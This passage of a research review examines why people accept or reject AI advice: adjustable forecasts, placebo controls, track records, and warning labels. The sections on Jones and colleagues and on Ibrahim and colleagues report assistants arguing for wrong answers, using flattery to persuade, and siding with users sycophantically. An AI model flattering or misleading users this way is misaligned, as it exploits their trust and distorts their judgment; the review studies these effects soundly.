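Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people dislike errors they cannot prevent, and so might accept an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real American high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts, and the researchers truthfully told everyone that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

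Three of the four groups had to choose at the start between using the model's forecasts and relying entirely on their own, made without seeing the model's. These three groups differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. The fourth group saw every model forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change to its forecasts | Reduction in error compared with the fixed model (Cohen's d) |
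|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed model) | 32% | none | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles | 0.56 |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles | 0.51 |
| Use them freely | no choice to make | 8.2 percentiles | 0.67 |

The average changes in the two middle rows cover only people who chose the model. The last column comes from the published test statistics and compares whole groups, including people who turned the model down. All three groups with some control made significantly smaller errors than the fixed-model group. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to greater use of the model, since people in the fixed-model group were no worse at forecasting.

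The group that used the forecasts freely did at least as well as the others, although its members changed the forecasts the most. All of them saw the model's forecasts, and no one's average error exceeded 28 percentiles. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the model's forecasts to people who would otherwise have refused them.

Being able to adjust the forecast gave participants no information about the model, whose average error they all knew. Unlike a voice or a badge, though, it let them change the answer. The model's accuracy stays the same, but the user's final forecast may be better or worse than the model's. The switching formula from the start of the report doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that people either accept the AI's answer unchanged or keep their own.

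Users may also have a good reason to want this control, since those who believe they can spot some of the model's mistakes should prefer a model they can correct. If that were their only reason, they should care how much they can correct it.

### How little control is enough

The second experiment tested this with 816 people recruited online. They did the same task and were offered either a fixed model or one whose output they could adjust by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Of those offered the fixed model, 47% chose to use it. The share was 71% when people could adjust the output by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust it by up to 2.

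The forecast typically misses by 17.5 percentiles, so adjusting it by 2 percentiles would only cut that to 15.5, even if the user always moved it in the right direction. Yet allowing this adjustment raised uptake by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as allowing one five times as large. With about 200 people in each group, the larger adjustment is unlikely to have raised uptake by more than about 12 points over the smaller one. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but don't care much about having more.

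People who chose the model didn't use all the control they had. They changed its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. All three adjustable versions led to smaller errors than the fixed model, with implied effects between 0.26 and 0.40 standard deviations. The gains were smaller than in the laboratory, partly because more people were willing to use the fixed model.

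People seem to like being able to adjust a forecast whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment with 2,014 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others those of a previous participant, and told both groups that the forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%. Participants were therefore reluctant to rely on either source, and more reluctant when the source was human.

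### Satisfaction and belief in the model

In the third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned half to a fixed model, a quarter to a model they could adjust by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to one they could use freely. Participants then rated the process, learned their average error, and chose a method for the second round.

People who could change the forecasts were about half a standard deviation more satisfied with the process. Those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. Being able to change the forecasts raised people's confidence that the process had worked well by less, and that increase was not statistically significant.

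Being able to adjust the model also seemed to improve people's opinion of it. Those who could adjust it rated it higher relative to themselves, both for confidence and for estimated accuracy. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had started with a fixed model. Their opinion became more accurate, because the model was better than most of its users. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may have felt better about the model because they were satisfied with the process, in which case they would have felt better about a poor model too.

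The difference may also be partly because people with the fixed model only looked at its forecasts in the first round and made none themselves. They learned how far the model had missed but got no feedback on their own judgment, so they could more easily imagine doing better. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### When the changes cost more than they gain

Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often make a good model's forecasts worse by adjusting them. But they argue that refusing to use the model does more damage, so an organisation may have to "accept this error so that, overall, people make less error". They also warn that forcing employees to use the model may cause dissatisfaction or pressure for a change of system. Letting people make only small adjustments keeps most of the model's accuracy and makes the model acceptable to them.

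The argument depends on three quantities: how much better the model is than the person, how many more people use it because they can adjust it, and how much their changes reduce its accuracy. In the second round of the third experiment, people who used the model without changes missed by 18.20 percentiles on average, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.50, so the model was better by 6.30. If usage matched the second experiment, 47% of people would use a fixed model and 70% would use an adjustable one.

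With the fixed model, the average error across everyone is

0.47 × 18.20 + 0.53 × 24.50 = 21.54.

The control brings in another 23% of people, each of whom would cut their error by 6.30 if they left the forecasts alone. That lowers the average by 1.45. But all 70% who use the adjustable model can now spoil its forecasts, and each percentile of accuracy they lose raises the average by 0.70. The gain and the loss cancel out when

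loss from changes = rise in uptake × model's advantage ÷ uptake with the control,

which here is 0.23 × 6.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 2.07 percentiles. The control improves the average if people's changes cost less than this.

In the same round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.90 on average. That was slightly less than the error of people who used the forecasts unchanged, though the difference could easily be chance. At 70% uptake, the overall average error would fall to 19.88. People who changed the forecasts freely missed by 20.25, which was 2.05 more than people who used them unchanged. That added error would almost exactly cancel the benefit of 70% uptake, leaving the overall average at 21.53.

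These figures only illustrate what a company might see, because they combine uptake from one experiment with errors from another. People in the second round also chose their own method, so better forecasters may have favoured some methods over others. In the first round, the researchers assigned the methods, which avoids that problem. People with the fixed model made significantly smaller errors than those who changed it freely (p = 0.021) and about the same errors as those with a limit of 10.

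In an experiment from an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 1,040 people to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and offered them a model whose forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it, compared with 77% of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. Although more people chose the adjustable model, the two groups' errors were about the same (p = 0.82). Those who could overrule the model moved the ten forecasts they were free to change by an average of 4.2 ranks, nearly as much as the model's average error.

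Another part of the explanation is that people who turned the model down made larger errors in this group than in the fixed-model group (9.0 ranks compared with 7.7). Once a control has led most people to accept the model, those who still refuse may be unusually careless. The worked example does not account for this possibility because it assigns the same error to everyone who refuses the model.

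When each change was limited to 5 ranks, about as many people chose the model (75%) and their forecasts were somewhat more accurate, although the advantage over the fixed model was not significant (p = 0.097). Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes, because a person allowed ten changes of any size can still make ten large mistakes.

The break-even loss shrinks as the model's advantage shrinks. If the model is no better than the alternative, extra uptake doesn't improve accuracy, and any harmful change is a net loss. If the person is the better judge, a control that leads them to use the model lowers accuracy unless their changes improve its forecasts enough to make up the difference.

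### People who miss the largest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to forecast the same kind of test results. Participants chose between a statistical model's estimates and another person's, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. The researchers had selected human estimates that never differed from the model's by more than 2 percentiles. Of the participants, 108 had to accept whatever estimate they received, and 184 could change it by any amount.

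Even without control, participants chose the model 66% of the time, so they showed no aversion to it. The option to make changes raised this share by 7 percentage points. The increase is much smaller than those Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the choice was also different. Their participants had to give up their own judgment to use a fixed model, whereas people without control in this experiment gave up their own judgment whichever source they chose.

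The changes made the forecasts worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the estimates and 18.0 when they could change them (p = 0.04). Because both groups started from almost identical estimates, the difference must come from the changes. Being able to make changes still raised people's confidence in their forecasts, to 48 on a scale up to 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't.

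Even a loss of 0.6 percentiles takes a fair amount of extra uptake to offset. If the alternative to the model had been as poor as the unaided forecasts in the worked example, a rise in uptake from 66% to 73% would have offset a loss of about 0.6 percentiles (0.07 × 6.30 ÷ 0.73), so letting users change the output would have left average accuracy about the same. Uptake might have risen by more, though, if people had been choosing between the model and their own judgment.

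The pattern of the changes is more worrying than their average effect, because participants changed the least accurate estimates less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 64% of the more accurate estimates and 60% of the least accurate quarter, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. When they made a change, they moved the more accurate estimates by 11.3 percentiles and the least accurate ones by 9.6. An ideal supervisor would leave good estimates alone and make large corrections to bad ones.

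Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, since participants changed 63% of all estimates when they could have submitted the pre-filled number with a click. They may have had no way to see the largest errors. A student who shows every sign of being good at maths but does badly on the test will mislead both a statistical model and a person who has the same nine facts. Participants also tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, perhaps because those students' profiles seemed to point clearly in one direction.

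People may make better changes when they have information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues make this point and warn that a tight limit could then do harm by blocking large, justified corrections. In the hiring experiment described earlier, participants had a basis for overruling the AI because they had information it lacked about how well a candidate's personality fitted the job. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no such basis and received no feedback to learn from.

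Other research also suggests that people with the final say may not catch a system's mistakes. In two experiments by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao showed people an algorithm's stock-price forecasts and let them submit any forecast they liked. Without a practice stage, participants' average reliance on a good algorithm did not differ significantly from their reliance on a poor one.

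This matters for regulation because a right to overrule a system can look like a safeguard. Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects. Sele and Chugunova argue against making human supervision the default for every automated decision, since it may increase acceptance of a system while making its decisions less accurate. Their participants would probably disagree. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

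### Control over the model and insight into it

Later work has also found the effect on uptake, but not for every form of user control. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, repeated an experiment on what they call outcome control, in which users decide how to use a model's predictions. They also tested process control, in which users influence how the model is built. They recruited participants on the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

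The results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control, and Cheng and Chouldechova point out that such experiments are hard to reproduce. Letting people choose the type of algorithm reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change which facts about a case the model used did not. People with both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one. A workshop version of the research, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, concludes that involving users does not always make them rely on a model more.

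If any feeling of involvement were enough to reduce aversion to an algorithm, choosing its inputs should have done so too. Choosing which facts a model considers is a real influence, arguably a more meaningful one than moving a forecast by 2 percentiles. Control over the final forecast may explain part of the difference, since people who adjust a forecast have that control and people who pick the inputs must accept whatever the model produces. It can't be the whole explanation, because people who pick the type of algorithm must also accept its output, and that choice did reduce aversion.

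Another way to make a model acceptable is to show people how it works. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared this with letting them adjust its predictions. In the experiment, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. They knew that the model's predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Some could not change the predictions, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could use them freely. About half of each group also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's predictions.

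The option to adjust raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%, close to the rise in the second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. The graphs made little difference, with 63.9% choosing the model after seeing them and 60.2% without. That comparison covers only 180 people, since those who used the model freely had no choice to make, and the result is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 18. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that adjustability makes people more likely to choose the model than that transparency has no such effect.

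| | Average error with graphs | Average error without graphs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 121.6 bicycles | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjust by up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Use freely | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Errors were lower with the graphs in all three groups, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They also point out that participants saw the graphs before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and may not have studied them. Understanding a graph takes more effort than seeing the benefit of an adjustable forecast.

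This model had a much larger advantage over its users than the one for test results, so letting users adjust it could help more. If those who chose the fixed model missed by 80 bicycles, the model's average error, those who refused it must have missed by about 179, since the group's average was 128.3. If people who refused the adjustable model did equally badly, its users missed by about 85. Their changes would then have added about 5 bicycles to the model's error, far below the break-even increase of about 30.

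Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses once they see its predictions. Luck may explain part of this result, because small random changes to 20 predictions will sometimes reduce the average error. Even the most successful group missed by 100 bicycles on average, 20 more than the model alone.

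### Controls that change nothing

People may like being able to change a forecast because they feel in control or because they hope for a better result, and these reasons are hard to separate when the changes are real. Controls that do nothing remove the second reason, provided that users believe they work. These placebo controls are common outside computing. CNN describes pedestrian crossings and lifts with buttons that have no effect, and quotes Ellen Langer, the psychologist behind the photocopier experiment mentioned earlier. Langer, who coined the phrase "illusion of control", says that taking some action gives people a sense of control, which feels good.

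Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control*, tested a placebo control on social media. People browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly selected posts by popularity but actually put them in random order. They were about one point more satisfied, on a seven-point scale, than people without a slider. Some also came up with reasons why posts that didn't seem to fit the setting did match it.

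*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect from a larger experiment. In it, 762 American adults browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a placebo slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues estimate that having a control raised satisfaction by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a 96% chance that the increase was below 0.45 points. In follow-up experiments, regular Twitter users browsing their own feeds were no more satisfied on average with a popularity slider than without one.

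Hsu and colleagues suggest that the slider in the 2018 experiment may have been useful even though it didn't work as described. That feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones. Their own feed let people scroll freely within the minute, so the slider was less useful. An experiment that overlooks this kind of practical benefit will exaggerate the effect of feeling in control.

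The slider's effect was also limited because only 64 of the 226 people with a placebo slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of a high rating for feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one, and neither was the group with the swap button. The researchers conclude that the effect came from people's expectations of the slider, not from its presence or the pleasure of clicking. However, participants chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

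Neither experiment asked people to rely on an answer, and a feed has no correct order against which to measure accuracy. The nearest equivalent in a task with right answers is the model that people could adjust by only 2 percentiles. That control was almost a placebo, since it could barely change the forecasts, but it raised uptake by 21 points. Unlike people browsing a feed, though, the forecasters were deciding whether to give up their own judgment for the whole task, and the control let them keep a little of it.

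The forecasters also did not necessarily overrate what their small adjustments could achieve. A forecaster may want the final say even while knowing that 2 percentiles will hardly matter. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred unless it actually improved their chances.

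## Whether experience corrects the effect

In most of the experiments described so far, people briefly used a system that was new to them, and few learned which of its answers were wrong. A voice, a title or an adjustable forecast might therefore raise trust only until people have seen enough of a system's answers to judge it by its record.

### How a record outweighs a cue

Suppose a user knows that a system is right either 90% or 60% of the time, but not which. A right answer is 1.5 times as likely from the better system (0.9 ÷ 0.6), so each one multiplies the odds that this is the better system by 1.5. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the worse system (0.4 ÷ 0.1), so each one divides the odds by 4. After three right answers and two wrong ones, the user should multiply their starting odds by

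1.5³ × 0.25² ≈ 0.21.

After the five answers, a user who started at even odds ends at about 0.2 to 1, a 17% chance that the system is the better one. If a famous logo or a confident voice had led the same user to start at 9 to 1, the same answers would still leave them at about 1.9 to 1, or 65%.

However many answers the user sees, the cue keeps the odds nine times as high as they would be without it, but this matters less as evidence accumulates. If the system is right 60% of the time, about seven more answers will usually lower the odds by a factor of nine. The correction is much slower when the possible accuracy rates are closer together. If the user is deciding between 95% and 90%, and the true rate is 90%, it takes more than 100 answers to offset the cue.

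All of this requires the user to learn which answers were wrong. Someone who learns nothing about the five answers has no reason to change their odds of 9 to 1. Someone who discovers one of the two errors but mistakes the other for a right answer multiplies their odds by 1.5⁴ × 0.25, or about 1.27. They end at about 11 to 1, more confident than they began.

People who trust a system may be the least likely to discover its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that some people trust chatbots by default and rarely check their answers, even with a search engine available. The two main predictors of reliance were prior trust in chatbots and how difficult the question seemed for a chatbot. The effect of a cue that raises trust could therefore last longer than the arithmetic suggests, because the cue discourages the checking that would correct it. In the experiment described earlier,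 for example, few people opened the source links, but unopened links improved their opinion of the answers.

### Learning from an assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and stated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

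The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. It defended the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The assistant used GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, and its instructions allowed it to make false statements, so its error rate doesn't measure either model's accuracy.

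In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, they switched to the assistant's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 128 students in the second experiment never saw the correct answers, and the assistant's record made no detectable difference: they switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, respectively.

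Even with feedback, most students followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that unsure students would have switched about 40% of the time by chance, well below the observed 61%. The same students rated this assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, so their stated trust had fallen further than their behaviour suggests.

In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time, each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for a wrong answer. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave the assistant's answer without reasons. The table shows how often students switched from their correct answer to the assistant's wrong one.

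| Assistant's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more students in conversation than the one that had always been right, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). With 97 students in the two groups, the assistant that had always been right might actually have been up to about 10 points more persuasive, still far less than the 46-point gap with feedback.

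Every switch in this table was a mistake, and feedback did not always make switching less common. In conversations, feedback cut these mistakes from 48% to 21% when the assistant had always been wrong, but they were more common with feedback when it had always been right (67% compared with 38%). Four confirmed successes led most students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. They had learned the assistant's average accuracy from the feedback, but could not learn from it that this particular answer was an exception.

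Conversation persuaded more people than hints in every condition, even when people knew the assistant had made four errors (21% compared with 6%). With feedback, the odds of switching were about six times as high in conversation as with a hint if the assistant had always been right, and about four times as high if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much the assistant's record affected switching. As in the updating example, errors lower the odds but leave the head start in place. But a conversation also contains arguments that a careful listener can test, so it isn't an empty cue.

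Students without feedback did notice some of the assistant's errors. In the second experiment, they thought the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often. In the third experiment, students without feedback discussed the first four questions with the assistant. Those who disagreed with it accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But students who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable.

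Participants' resistance to false claims also depended on how sure they already were of the right answer. Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI assistant arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point when they were 50% confident. People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer, which is when they are least able to notice its errors.

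### Human advisors and flattery

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Both kinds of advisor had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them. The decision-makers were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Across the five questions, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time.

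On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisors may have gained little from a good record because they explained even right answers badly, with one claiming that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

The researchers didn't tell people what kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long. So the experiment can't separate the effect of trust in AI from the effect of longer or better-informed arguments.

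The first time the AI disagreed with a participant, before it had any record, it persuaded them 83% of the time. A perfect record did not raise this figure significantly. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. If people already rely this heavily on a plain chatbot, a name or a friendly style can't increase their reliance much, which may partly explain the null results for those cues.

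Jones and colleagues also used an AI model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When an AI assistant disagreed with a participant, its odds of success were 1.83 times as high if it used flattery, after adjusting for other tactics. Because an assistant may be more likely to flatter a participant who already sounds half-convinced, the researchers also looked at its opening message alone and adjusted for how the participant had begun. Flattery in that message was associated with odds of success 2.49 times as high.

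This remains a correlation, because flattery was not assigned at random. The flood-barrier experiment did randomly assign a warm style that included praise, and that style did not make the assistant more persuasive. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Jones and colleagues varied accuracy and feedback, not voices, names or logos, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether experience corrects the effect of such cues. Their participants also earned nothing for accuracy and had only five conversations in one session. A direct test would give people the same answers with and without a cue, tell some of them after each answer whether it was right, and measure whether the cue's effect shrinks over many questions.

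### Humanlike agents whose advice gets worse

A cue might also change how much each error lowers trust. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. They found that trust in the more humanlike agents held up better, an effect they called trust resilience. The difference between agents was larger when people faced more uncertainty, and it largely disappeared when the agents behaved as a person might to repair trust.

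Resilient trust is harmful when advice is getting worse, as it was here. It could be useful after an isolated error by a good system, because it would counteract algorithm aversion.

A cue that only raises initial trust can make that trust look more resilient for a while, so a slower fall in trust doesn't prove that people forgave the humanlike agents more readily. In the updating example, someone who starts at 9 to 1 goes from 90% to 65% confidence in having the better system, a fall of 25 points. Someone who starts at even odds goes from 50% to 17%, a fall of 33 points, even though both give every error the same weight.

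In a later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words, first alone and then with a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer. The recommendations fell from 100% reliable to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently for different agents, but they report little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Every participant dealt with all four agents, which may have encouraged them to compare the agents' records. Together, the two results give little reason to expect that a human face will keep people trusting a failing system for long.

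Humanlike features can help people correct their trust if the features carry information. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an earlier study in which a cartoon character shrugged to show that a partly automated vehicle was uncertain. People who saw the character trusted the vehicle more, but they also calibrated their trust better and responded faster.

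*The Decision to Verify* reports that a warm style made users more inclined to agree with a chatbot, particularly when conflicting information left them uncertain. This fits the 2016 finding that humanlike features mattered more under uncertainty. It also suggests that checking an answer may not cancel the effect of a cue if the search turns up conflicting answers.

### Warnings that never change

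Many chatbots display a standing disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". This is easier to provide than feedback but much less informative. It is equally true of a system that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time, so it can't help a user tell them apart, and it doesn't identify the wrong answers. A disclaimer could still reduce overreliance by prompting people to think or check, as randomly placed expressions of doubt did in the medical experiment described earlier.

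*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that warning on 186 medical students. For each of three ambiguous cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The data are less conclusive than the title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also rarely followed the advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students and 51% of the others explained why they disagreed with the AI (p = 0.059). This is weak evidence that the warning made them more critical without changing what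 they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes for a similar reason.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific warnings in a much larger experiment. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and some saw one stating only that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, either alone or with a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

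The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, and trust in its moral qualities by 0.16 to 0.18. Neither warning significantly reduced participants' belief that they had been in the right, or increased their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The results show a less clear contrast than the title suggests. The warnings lowered participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered trust in the chatbot's performance. Only the drop in trust was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The data are also consistent with a reduction in that belief of up to 0.20 standard deviations, above the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth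 detecting. The safest conclusion is that any effect of the warnings was small.

A disclaimer could even raise trust if people take it as a sign of honesty. In Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), one respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. The survey of 52 people is weak evidence of how often this happens. It found no significant effect of the disclaimer's position, but its main measure was how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them. They gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one.

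One experiment did find that a fixed disclaimer helped. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two logic questions from an American law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers selected a mix of good and bad advice, so the accuracy of the advice doesn't measure the model's ability. For some participants, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

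On the logic questions, the reminder lowered the rate of switching to wrong advice from 56% to 44%, while the rate of switching to right advice went from 66% to 71%. The ratio of right to wrong switches, calculated from these rates, rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The reminder was the same sentence after right and wrong advice, so any real improvement must have come from people examining the arguments more carefully. On the jars, people with the reminder gave the advice less weight but were not detectably better at telling good advice from bad.

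The evidence that the reminder helped on the logic questions is weak. It comes from only two questions, and Bo and colleagues tested three interventions on several measures, so one result with a p-value of 0.04 could easily have arisen by chance. The reminder also did not significantly improve participants' final scores. Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore repeated warnings. Their participants received advice only four times, and someone who has seen the reminder under hundreds of answers may no longer read it.
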